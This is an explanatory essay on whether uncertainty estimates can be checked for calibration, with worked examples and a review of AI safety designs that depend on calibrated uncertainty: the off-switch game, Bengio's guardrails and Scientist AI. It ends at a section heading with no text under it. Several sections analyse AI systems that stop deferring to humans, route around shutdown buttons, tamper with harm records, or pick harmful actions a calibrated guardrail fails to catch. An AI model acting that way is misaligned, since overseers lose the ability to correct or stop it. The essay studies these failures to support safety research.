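# The meta-calibration problem: how to know whether an uncertainty estimate is itself well calibrated

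## What calibration means and what checking it involves

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster, whether a person, a weather service or a computer program, is calibrated if about 10% of the cases it gives a 10% chance turn out true, and the same holds for every other probability it uses. Calibration matters whenever somebody acts on the estimate. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a program that estimates from a retinal scan how likely a patient is to have an eye disease. Two patients with estimates of 0.1% and 30% are both probably healthy, but a doctor would likely order more tests for the second. If a tenth of the patients given 0.1% actually have the disease, the doctor is sending home people who needed those tests.

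Some designs for safe AI use numbers of this kind to decide when a system may act and when it must stop or ask. Such designs need some way of finding out whether the numbers are right, and the check is itself uncertain. That is the meta-calibration problem: how to know whether an uncertainty estimate is calibrated when the check could also be wrong. (Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales (2021), in *Meta-Calibration*, use the same word for something else, a method of training neural networks.)

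### The definition

In symbols, a forecaster is calibrated when

E[Y | f(X)] = f(X)

X is the information the forecaster has in a given case, such as today's pressure readings or one retinal scan. The rule f turns that information into a probability, so f(X) is the stated probability. Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. E denotes an average, and the vertical bar means that the average is taken only over cases with the same stated probability. Because Y is always 0 or 1, the left-hand side is how often the event happens in those cases. Statisticians call this frequency, as a function of the stated probability, the calibration function. For a calibrated forecaster, it always equals the stated probability.

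Calibration is defined over groups of cases. On any one day it either rains or stays dry, and neither result can confirm or refute an 80% forecast of rain.

Suppose a forecaster says 80% on a hundred occasions and the event happens on 65 of them. The observed frequency, 0.65, is lower than the stated probability, 0.80, so the forecaster is overconfident by 15 percentage points. A reliability diagram plots observed frequency (vertical axis) against stated probability (horizontal axis). Perfectly calibrated forecasts fall on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. This forecaster's point is at 0.80 across and 0.65 up, 0.15 below the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean that events happen more often than the forecaster says. *Calibrate* (2022) traces the diagram to a table that Hallenbeck devised in 1920 for assessing rain forecasts.

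If a forecaster uses only a few round numbers, a calibration plot needs one point for each. A neural network may never output the same probability twice, so analysts sort its forecasts into bins of similar values and plot one point per bin.

### Two scores

Analysts who want a single number instead of a plot mostly use the expected calibration error (ECE) or the Brier score. ECE is the average absolute gap between stated probability and true frequency. Because nobody observes the true frequency, analysts usually estimate ECE by grouping forecasts into bins. They take the absolute gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the forecasts. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and it needs no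 bins. Lower values are better for both measures.

Here are ten invented rain forecasts.

| Day | Stated chance of rain | Outcome (1 = rain) | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

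The last column adds up to 2.12, so the Brier score is 0.212. It rained on three of the four days with a forecast of 0.9, a frequency of 0.75 and a gap of 0.15. It rained on one of the two days with a forecast of 0.6, a gap of 0.10, and on one of the four days with a forecast of 0.2, a gap of 0.05. Weighting each gap by its share of the days gives an ECE of 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.10. Putting all ten days into one bin would give 0.06 instead, because it rained less often than the high forecasts predicted and more often than the low ones did, and these errors partly cancel.

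Unlike ECE, the Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the lowest (best) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is p but announces x, the expected score is p(x − 1)² + (1 − p)x², which simplifies to (x − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on x, and the first is smallest when x equals p.

As Pavlovic (2025) explains in *Understanding Model Calibration*, the usual ECE for a model that sorts images into several classes uses only the probability of the class the model ranks highest. Suppose two models both rank "no creature" first with equal confidence, but one gives most of the remaining probability to "person" and the other to "animal". ECE treats these outputs as identical, though a self-driving car might need to respond to them differently. A low published ECE may therefore concern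 a different probability from the one a decision depends on.

### Calibration is not knowledge

If it rains on 30% of days in some town, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated in the long run but gives no information about which days will be wet. In the ten-day table, it rained on five days, so a forecaster who said 50% every day would have an ECE of 0, better than the 0.10 of the forecaster in the table. But saying 50% every day would give a Brier score of 0.25, which is worse than the table forecaster's 0.212.

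The two scores disagree because the Brier score measures two things at once. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) splits it into the sum of a calibration score, which averages the squared gaps between forecasts and frequencies, and a refinement score, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among days that received the same forecast. The sum is 0.012 + 0.200 for the forecaster in the table and 0 + 0.250 for the rival. The first forecaster's total is lower because, unlike the rival, it sorted the days into wetter and drier groups, though its forecasts did not quite match the frequencies in those groups.

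A forecaster can sort days perfectly and still label them with the wrong probabilities. In an example from Foster and Hart, rain falls on every odd day and never on an even one. A forecaster who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days has a refinement score of 0, the best possible, and a calibration score of 1/16. Anyone who studies the record can correct these forecasts by reading 75% as 100% and 25% as 0%. This is recalibration, which means adjusting stated probabilities by a rule fitted to past outcomes. Recalibration cannot help a forecaster who says 50% every day, because the forecast is the same on rainy and dry days.

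The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows discrimination, which is a forecaster's ability to tell events from non-events. To draw it, an analyst predicts an event whenever the forecast exceeds a threshold, varies the threshold, and plots the share of events correctly predicted against the share of non-events wrongly predicted as events. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) points out that the curve depends only on the order of the forecasts. Halving every stated probability leaves the curve unchanged, but a previously calibrated forecaster would no longer be calibrated.

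Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone. That is right for picking experts, but someone who acts on a threshold still needs calibrated forecasts. A picnicker who cancels only when the chance of rain exceeds 80%, and who relies on the forecaster with the 75% and 25% labels, gets wet on every odd day despite having perfect information. The *Calibration* page on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, gives a similar case. Person A is 60% sure of each prediction and right 60% of the time. Person B is 99% sure and right 90% of the time. B is the better predictor but is wrong ten times as often as the stated confidence implies, so a safety margin based on the 99% would be too thin by the same factor.

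### Three questions

Deciding whether to trust a stated probability involves three separate questions. Did past forecasts match outcomes? How sure can we be that they did, given limited data? Will the match hold for the next case?

Checking whether past forecasts matched outcomes takes only arithmetic if somebody wrote the forecasts down beforehand and the outcomes are clear. Outcomes are often unclear, however. Pavlovic notes that the people who label images for machine learning frequently disagree, with good reason, about what a picture shows. A majority vote then settles what counts as true, so the model's calibration partly reflects how well it agrees with the vote.

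How strong the evidence from a calibration check is depends on the number of forecasts. If a calibrated forecaster makes 100 forecasts at 80%, the chance that 65 or fewer come true is well under one in a thousand, so 65 out of 100 is strong evidence of overconfidence. Thirteen out of 20 is the same frequency, but a calibrated forecaster would do that badly about 9% of the time by chance. A small sample can also hide overconfidence. A forecaster whose 80% forecasts really come true 65% of the time will still look calibrated in about 12% of samples of 20, with 16 or more forecasts coming true.

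Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, build this reasoning into the reliability diagram. They assume the forecaster is calibrated, simulate the outcomes many times, and shade the band where the curve falls 90% of the time. A curve that leaves the band is evidence of miscalibration, while deviations within it may be noise. The method also assumes that the cases are independent, or at least interchangeable, which they caution may not hold in practice. For example, seven wet days from one slow storm carry less information than seven wet days from separate storms. Estimates of ECE also have errors, and Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, are among those working on reliable upper limits for calibration error from a finite dataset.

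More data of the same kind does not show whether a model will stay calibrated on future cases. A thousand scans from one hospital can show very precisely how well calibrated a program is there, but Rudner and Toner observe that the same program may fail at a second hospital with different equipment. They call this difference distribution shift, and note that nothing guarantees a seemingly well-calibrated model will stay calibrated on data meaningfully unlike its training data. Engineers can prepare for shifts they foresee, such as snow when a self-driving car trained in San Francisco is moved to Boston. Unforeseen shifts are harder to prepare for, because even a long past record contains no examples of them.

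### Confidence in the confidence

Any answer to the question about limited data is itself a statement of confidence. An analyst might be 90% sure that a forecaster's probabilities are right to within five points, but that 90% could be miscalibrated. In the LessWrong post *arradiat's shortform*, arradiat complains that AI safety research mostly studies whether a model's uncertainty is accurate and hardly ever whether the tool that judges the model gives accurate uncertainty about its own verdicts. A study of the tool would have its own error rate, and so would any further study of that error rate.

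Hume raised this worry in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Even good mathematicians make mistakes, so a sensible person tempers their confidence in a calculation by recalling how often such calculations went wrong before. But that estimate of their own reliability could also be mistaken, which calls for a new doubt, and so on without end. Hume thought that each doubt must reduce confidence further, until there remained "nothing of the original probability".

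The arithmetic does not support Hume. Thomas Reid replied in 1785 that a favourable check ought to strengthen a belief, and that an endless series of shrinking reductions can have a finite sum. If the first doubt lowers the probability by four percentage points and each later doubt lowers it by half as much as the one before, the total loss never exceeds eight points. Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2011), in *An Endless Hierarchy of Probabilities*, likewise argue that the original proposition can still have a definite probability under such a hierarchy. These replies defend the existence of a definite probability, but the meta-calibration problem is about whether that probability is right. If the same judgment supplies every layer, the layers can all share the same mistake and still agree with each other.

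Millican's *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason* gives a more useful reply by working through a case that Hume left abstract. Someone solves a quadratic equation, stands to lose $1,000 if the answer is wrong, and can buy insurance. Past results show that 95% of such answers are correct, so $50 is a fair price. The natural way to check the 95% is to recount the record. Assessing how reliable the person's estimates are helps only in the unusual situation where the person has made many such estimates before and independent feedback showed that they were, say, three points too high every time. Then 95% should become 92%, and the fair price $80. Without that feedback, the further assessment adds no information, so there is no reason to make it.

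A record of outcomes that does not depend on the judgment under test can therefore stop the regress. Further opinions about the reliability of that judgment add nothing to the record. Hume's first step relied on such a record, a "history of all the instances" in which the understanding had erred or succeeded.

However, the number of outcomes needed grows quickly with each level. A commenter in the forum thread *What does it mean to have certainty over a degree of certainty?* says that checking one's certainty about a probability takes more data than checking the probability. A hundred forecasts at 80% give one verdict on whether the 80% is sound. Finding out whether such verdicts are right nine times in ten would take dozens of them, each with its own hundred forecasts and an independent way to check it. Millican's equation-solver has few past cases to consult at the third level and almost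 certainly none at the fourth.

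## Safety designs that depend on calibrated uncertainty

A wrong probability would make Millican's equation-solver pay the wrong price for insurance, but in an AI safety design it could let a machine act when somebody should have stopped it. One such design makes the machine unsure what people want, so that it has a reason to consult them. Another adds a guardrail, a component that blocks any proposed action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold.

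### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Their model has a robot and a human. The robot's aim is to do what is best for the human, but it does not know exactly what that is. It is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and can

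- act at once, which yields U,
- switch itself off, which yields 0, or
- propose the action and wait, after which the human either lets it go ahead (U) or switches it off (0).

A rational human lets the robot go ahead unless U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U when the action is good and 0 when it is bad. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two moves is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

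This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could be above zero and could also be below it.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the result with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves 60% of the time, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If Rob is surer that she will like the hotel, with values between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the advantage of asking falls from 8 to 0.5.

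On these assumptions Rob's probabilities hardly need to be right. Asking is free and Alice never errs, so any chance of harm above zero is reason enough to ask. Accuracy starts to matter when asking has a cost. Suppose that an action is worth +1 if harmless and −10 if harmful, that asking costs 0.05, and that the human blocks harmful actions and no others. If the chance of harm is p, then

value of acting = (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p

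value of asking = (1 − p) − 0.05 = 0.95 − p

Asking is better than acting when 10p is more than 0.05, or when p is above 0.5%. The table compares four robots that follow this rule.

| Stated chance of harm | True chance of harm | Robot's move | Average result | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | acts | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 0.1% | 5% | acts | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 5% | asks | 0.90 | 0.90 |
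| 5% | 0.1% | asks | 0.949 | 0.989 |

A robot that estimates 0.1% when the truth is 5% gets half the payoff it could have had. One that estimates 1% is also overconfident but loses nothing, because 1% and 5% are both above the threshold. Overestimating the risk can make the robot ask needlessly, which loses at most 0.05, while underestimating it can make the robot fail to ask, which loses 9.95 if the action is certain to be harmful. An overconfident robot that doesn't ask also gives up the evidence that could correct it, since the human's decision is its only source of information about U in this game.

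Humans make mistakes too, and this gives the robot another quantity to estimate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is therefore more attractive when the robot is unsure and the human is good at telling helpful actions from harmful ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error. The choice again depends on how confident the robot is in itself and in the human.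 If the human in the worked example also blocks 5% of harmless actions, the threshold for asking rises from 0.5% to about 1%. So a robot with a perfect estimate of the chance of harm can still fail to ask because it underestimates the human's reliability.

Too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a designer who builds robots for unknown customers and can choose how uncertain each robot is. The robots did the most good when their uncertainty matched that of the correct Bayesian posterior, which is the belief that follows from the prior and the evidence by the rules of probability. Uncertainty beyond that level made the robots more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss was larger when they had more actions to choose from. The design therefore needs a calibrated robot, since the researchers concluded that an overconfident one will be hard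 to correct and an underconfident one ineffective.

### When the robot stops asking

The proof that waiting is never worse assumes that the robot's beliefs follow correctly from the evidence. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives cases where they do not. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework behind the game. In it, a machine learns what a human values by watching the human.) In one case, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign, and the robot evaluates the −50 as +54. The faulty robot then considers only 2 and 54 possible, and since both are higher than 1, it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. This costs the human 50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5, which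 is more than the gains in the other cases.

Adding a shutdown button does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot expects no benefit from shutting down. The error is in the robot's reward formula, which it treats as certain. The robot is uncertain only about the human's wishes, and its uncertainty about them is perfectly calibrated, since it gives each version a 50% chance and each is correct half the time. A calibration check that covered only the human's wishes would therefore miss the error.

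Carey then tried several repairs:

- If programmers hard-code obedience to the button, the average result rises to 0.9, since the healthy robot earns 1 and the faulty one shuts down. But if the faulty robot can take a route on which the button does not work, it does so and the losses return.
- A large reward for shutting down makes the healthy robot shut down as well, so nobody gains anything.
- A reward exactly equal to what the robot expects from carrying on works if the detour costs the robot a little, and fails if the detour brings it a small gain.

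One could reply that designers should make the robot uncertain about everything that could matter, including its own reward formula. Carey answers that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so real systems will use approximations that can contain errors. He would rather rely on a weaker assumption, for example that one small verified module works. That seems right for an off switch, because it must work when everything else has failed.

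Neth argues that Rob may stop asking Alice even without a programming error. Suppose Rob holds the confident belief about the hotel and thinks that Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, perhaps because she misspeaks or deceives herself. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε and booking at once is worth 40, so Rob stops asking once ε is above about 1.2%. Neth also doubts that Rob would always want to learn. The proof parallels I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation. Good's theorem assumes that the agent is certain it will update by the rules of probability. Exact updating is computationally intractable, so a real system would have reason to doubt that it will always update this way, and an agent with such doubts can sometimes rationally refuse free information.

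One reply is that a robot should not defer to somebody whose answers are unreliable. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records an early disagreement over whether this behaviour is a feature, as Milli and colleagues held, or a bug, as Carey did. Neth accepts that going ahead is reasonable if Rob started from reasonable beliefs, but the same reasoning can lead to terrible outcomes if Rob started from strange ones. The game was meant to spare designers from specifying human values correctly, and specifying the right starting beliefs about those values may be just as hard. Neth responds to the suggestion that failures to defer would be rare by arguing that a single one could be irreversible and that misleading signals are common among humans.

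Another problem arises when an AI has nothing left to learn from us. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. More generally, a robot can study people until no answer of theirs would change its estimate. Asking them then has a drawback and no benefit, so the robot stops asking. This is called the problem of fully updated deference, which is also the title of an article on the website Arbital that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites.

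Defenders can reply that a robot that has learned what people want will do it, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the human may still know some fact about the world that the robot lacks. The larger difficulty is that a robot that has settled on the wrong answer reports near certainty and doesn't ask the human, just like one that has settled on the right answer. Only evidence from outside the robot can distinguish the two, so the meta-calibration problem remains.

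Another reply is to stop deriving obedience from uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction across the decision problems it considers. It proposes several separate objectives in strict order of priority, with shutdown and the avoidance of catastrophic actions ranked above the task. A robot built this way would not need a calibrated estimate of human wishes to obey a shutdown command, but it would still need to estimate probabilities to recognise catastrophic actions in advance when their consequences are uncertain.

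### A guardrail that listens to the most worried theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, leave the agent as it is and check each action before it happens. Their guardrail works with a set of theories, each of which gives probabilities for observations and, for any action, a probability of harm. It starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates on the data D by Bayes' rule:

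P(theory | D) ∝ P(theory) × P(D | theory)

They compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A vote would fail whenever that member was in the minority. Following the most worried member would be safe, but someone will always predict disaster. The guardrail therefore searches for a theory that is both cautious and plausible. Here is an invented example for one proposed action.

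| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm under the theory | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 8% | 2% | 0.0016 |
| C | 2% | 60% | 0.0120 |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the posterior, is the sum of the last column, 1.45%. A guardrail that blocks actions above 5% would let this one through if it used the average. Bengio and colleagues' simpler rule picks the theory with the largest product, which is C, and uses its 60% chance of harm. They prove that if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the rule's estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm after enough data. The proof does not give how much data is needed.

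The paper also gives a rule that does not assume observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, since real ones seldom are. The rule ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. The estimate is the highest chance of harm among the theories kept. In the example, B has 8/98 of its combined probability, or about 8%, and C has 2%. With α at 5%, the guardrail keeps A and B, estimates the chance of harm at 2% and permits the action. With α at 1%, it also keeps C and blocks the action.

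How small α must be depends on the prior. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at all times and the estimate is never too low. For 95% assurance (δ = 5%), α must be below 0.05% if the true theory's prior probability is 1%, and below five in a hundred million if it is one in a million. In the second case, the set will contain so many theories that the guardrail may block almost everything. If the true theory's prior probability is zero, no α works.

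Outside a simulation, nobody knows what prior probability the true theory received, because nobody knows which theory is true. The 95% is therefore itself a statement of confidence that depends on an unchecked number. The cautious estimate still has an advantage over an average, because it doesn't need to be calibrated as long as it errs on the high side.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The machine explodes when a reward exceeds a limit, so the arms with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. They ran 10,000 games of at most 25 rounds for each setting. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, but as α approached 1 it rejected few and explosions were frequent. Even a guardrail given the true probabilities allowed many explosions at a threshold of 10%, because a player who takes a 10% risk 25 times has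 only a 7% chance of surviving.

At large values of α, the guardrail overestimated harm more often than the theory guaranteed, but most of the overestimates came from less dangerous actions. When the true chance of harm was 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated that chance. A check that averaged over all actions would have made this guardrail look cautious. The experiment also could not test the assumption about the prior, because the true theory was always one of the 1,024 that the guardrail started with.

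As long as outcomes are recorded correctly, a theory that predicts harm and one that predicts *recorded* harm fit the data equally well, however much data there is. If an agent then finds a way to tamper with the record, the data will favour the wrong theory, the one that predicts recorded harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest a partial defence, which is to set α small enough that the guardrail keeps both theories until the first tampering. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can then block the attempt.

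### The Scientist AI safety argument

Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, has since made this kind of guardrail part of a larger design called Scientist AI. Its core is a Predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, mid-2026) argues for the design's safety by setting out conditions under which training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. The training data separate established facts from records of what somebody said, so the Predictor should learn what is true and not just what people would say. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, with the aim of producing a system without goals of its own.

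Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software gets the Predictor's estimates of how likely a specified harm is if the answer is released and if it is withheld. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure will produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure will lead to harm, so the system returns no prediction. The formal rule compares log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so a rise from one in a million to two in a million counts about as much as a rise from 1% to 2%, unless the designers set a floor below which the rule ignores differences. The rule can therefore depend on very small probabilities, which are the hardest to check. It also uses the average probability of harm across theories, not the highest probability from any plausible theory. For the action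 in the three-theory table, it would start from 1.45%, whereas the 2024 guardrail could start from 60%.

The central theorem puts a limit on the chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group possible Predictors by how far they are from the ideal posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. For example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20000. This number is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. The errors may not be independent, because a single mistaken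 belief about what harms vulnerable people could produce most of them at once. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because training contains no signal that favours harmful consequences. Both arguments are informal. Tests could refute the claim about R by finding many dangerous Predictors in one group, but could not by themselves confirm it.

Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if it is calibrated to the Bayesian posterior, which is the best belief given the prior and the data. They acknowledge that this posterior can be wrong if the data are insufficient or the prior is bad. Their argument assumes that the set of possible theories includes a correct one, and that the mechanisms governing future events already appear in past data. The theorem also measures danger by the posterior, so if the posterior does not account for a hazard, a Predictor that matches the posterior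 does not count as dangerous. They write that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

They further assume that with enough computation the Predictor approaches the posterior on nearly all the questions it is asked in use. From this they derive "epistemic caution", meaning that confident answers the posterior does not support become rare. At a tolerance of 2%, for example, it would be a failure to give a harm a probability below 1% when the posterior gives it one above 2%. Rare failures can remain after any finite amount of training. The published summary of a talk by Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, makes the stronger claim that we can trust such a system when it expresses high confidence. Under its assumptions, the 2026 argument supports this claim for most questions, but not all. It also needs a separate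 assumption that many individually acceptable answers do not add up to an unacceptable risk.

The argument addresses hidden goals, and its stated scope excludes honest mistakes from lack of data or computation. If it succeeds, calibration tests would still be necessary, but they would be more informative, because a Predictor without goals has no reason to answer well in tests and badly afterwards.

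### How selection defeats a calibrated guardrail

A guardrail can be perfectly calibrated and still fail once an agent chooses among the actions it permits. Suppose it assigns a 1% probability of harm to each of 10,000 possible actions, of which 100 are certain to cause harm and 9,900 are harmless. Its estimates are calibrated over the full set because 1% of the actions are harmful, but they don't distinguish the harmful actions from the harmless ones. With a threshold of 2%, the guardrail permits them all. If an agent then picks the 100 actions with the highest reward and 50 of those are harmful, the rate of harm among the chosen actions is 50% rather than the estimated 1%.

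An agent without malice may still favor harmful actions if they serve its goal better, just as a factory may skip safety checks to save money. In the example, the agent picks half of the harmful actions and one in 198 of the harmless ones, so it is 99 times as likely to pick a given harmful action as a given harmless one. By Bayes' rule, this multiplies the odds that a chosen action is harmful by 99, from 1:99 to 1:1.

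Calibration allows this because it describes all the cases with the same stated probability taken together, not a subset picked using other information. If the agent chose 100 of the 10,000 actions at random, about one would be harmful. If the actions had different ratings and the agent chose those with the lowest, their ratings would still be right on average, provided the guardrail was calibrated at each value it used. The problem arises because the agent selects by reward, which carries information about harm that the guardrail has not taken into account.

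In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues list a closely related open problem, which is how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Their slot-machine experiment could not show the selection effect in this form because the agent and the guardrail learned from the same observations, so the agent had no extra information to select on.

One remedy is to give the guardrail all the information the agent has, including that this agent chose this action. In the example, the guardrail would then estimate a 50% chance of harm for each action and block all 100, including the 50 harmless ones. The Scientist AI design allows this, since its harm estimates can take the request's context into account, but its safety argument does not cover adversarial questions or the safety of agents built around the Predictor. Another remedy is to check calibration only on the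 actions the agent proposes. This works while the agent stays the same. If the agent keeps learning, it may discover which harmful actions get through and change what it proposes. The guardrail's own decisions would then have helped cause a distribution shift that makes its calibration record out of date.

### Advice and permission

An adviser whose probabilities are badly wrong can still be useful. If a safety team has time to inspect only 100 of 10,000 proposed actions, it just needs the adviser to rank them correctly, and ranking, as with the ROC curve, doesn't require calibration. Errors also matter less when the estimate is far from the decision threshold. In LawZero's toxin example, the system should refuse at 10% just as it does at 30%, so an error by a factor of three wouldn't change the decision. A cautious bound like the one in the 2024 guardrail is useful because it tends to be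 too high.

Suppose the robot in the worked example from the off-switch game understates every risk by a factor of k. It then acts without asking whenever the true chance of harm is below k × 0.5%, and its largest average loss from not asking is 0.05(k − 1). For k = 2 that is 0.05, the same as the loss from asking one question. For k = 50 it is 2.45, more than twice the value of a harmless action. Moderate miscalibration is therefore tolerable here, but someone has to check the robot's calibration to know that it is moderate.

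How an estimated probability of harm is used matters more than whether it is exactly right. A person who receives it as advice can combine it with other evidence and overrule it. But if a system automatically permits every action whose estimate falls below a threshold, nobody reviews the actions that pass, and the threshold limits risk as intended only if the estimates near it are right or too high. Ranking actions by risk cannot replace calibration, because a rule that permits the 99% of actions with the lowest scores does not show how many of them are harmful, and it would still permit 99% if every action became ten times as dangerous.

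*AI Safety* (2026), which discusses Scientist AI as one part of a wider safety system, describes three possible results of a guardrail's estimate: the action goes ahead, it goes to further checks or human approval, or the system withholds it and falls back on something safer. An uncalibrated estimate can help decide what people should look at first, but setting the threshold below which an action goes ahead unseen requires much stronger evidence. Human approval is also a safeguard only if the person can judge the action independently. A reviewer who approves everything the guardrail rates as safe adds no protection, because the guardrail's rating then effectively authorizes the action.

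## Whether a forecaster can vouch for its own calibration

When nobody can judge a forecast independently, the only assurance left is the forecaster's own opinion of its calibration. The statistician A. P. Dawid showed that a forecaster that obeys the laws of probability must be completely confident that it is well calibrated, whatever its record looks like.

### Dawid's theorem

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considered a weather forecaster who states a probability of rain for the next day, sees whether it rains, and then forecasts again. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that their probabilities obey the laws of probability, including when they update on new evidence. In effect, the forecaster starts with one probability distribution, Π, over everything that might happen, and calculates each forecast from Π and the events so far.

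Someone then picks a test set of days on which to compare the forecasts with the weather. It could contain every day, every Tuesday, or every day with a forecast close to 30%. The one restriction is that each day must be chosen using only information from before its outcome. Otherwise the person could pick just the dry days, and the frequency of rain would be zero whatever the forecasts were.

After k days, let ν_k be the number of days in the test set, p_k the share of them on which it rained, and π_k the average forecast for them. Dawid proved that, with Π-probability 1,

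if ν_k → ∞, then p_k − π_k → 0

If the test set contains infinitely many days, all with a forecast close to 30%, the forecaster is certain that close to 30% of them will be wet. The theorem's conclusion holds "with Π-probability 1", and Π is the forecaster's own distribution, so the theorem concerns what the forecaster believes about the weather, not what the weather will do.

The proof uses the fact that a coherent forecast is the forecaster's expectation of the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). The forecaster therefore expects the next day's error to average zero, whatever the earlier errors were. A running total of such errors is a martingale, the mathematical model of a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Dawid divides the error on the nth test day by n before adding it to the total. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 1/4, so the variance of the total never exceeds ¼(1 + 1/4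 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.41. A martingale with bounded variance converges, and a standard lemma about series then implies that the plain average of the errors goes to zero.

In one of Dawid's examples, a forecaster names a median each day for the next day's maximum temperature in Denver, a figure that the temperature is equally likely to exceed or not. Suppose that the temperature exceeds the median on 80 of the first 100 days. Anyone else would conclude that the medians are too low. But the forecaster gave each result a 50% chance after taking all the earlier results into account, so under Π the results are like independent flips of a fair coin. The chance of 80 or more heads in 100 flips is less than one in a billion. A coherent forecaster has to conclude that this happened by chance, and that the temperature has a 50% chance of exceeding the next median too. In Dawid's words, such a forecaster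 must dismiss the possibility of miscalibration "however strong the evidence against him might be".

Someone who answers a batch of questions without feedback can coherently doubt their own calibration. Suppose a person gives medians for the height of the Eiffel Tower, the freezing point of mercury and many other unrelated quantities, and then learns that 80% of the true values are higher. J. M. Harrison argued in 1977 that the mistake was to treat the answers as independent, since they all came from the same person's judgment. If the person allows for this at the start, a run of low answers becomes evidence that the remaining answers are also low. The daily forecaster, who does get feedback, cannot do this because coherence alone implies the independence.

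### Why self-correction is incoherent

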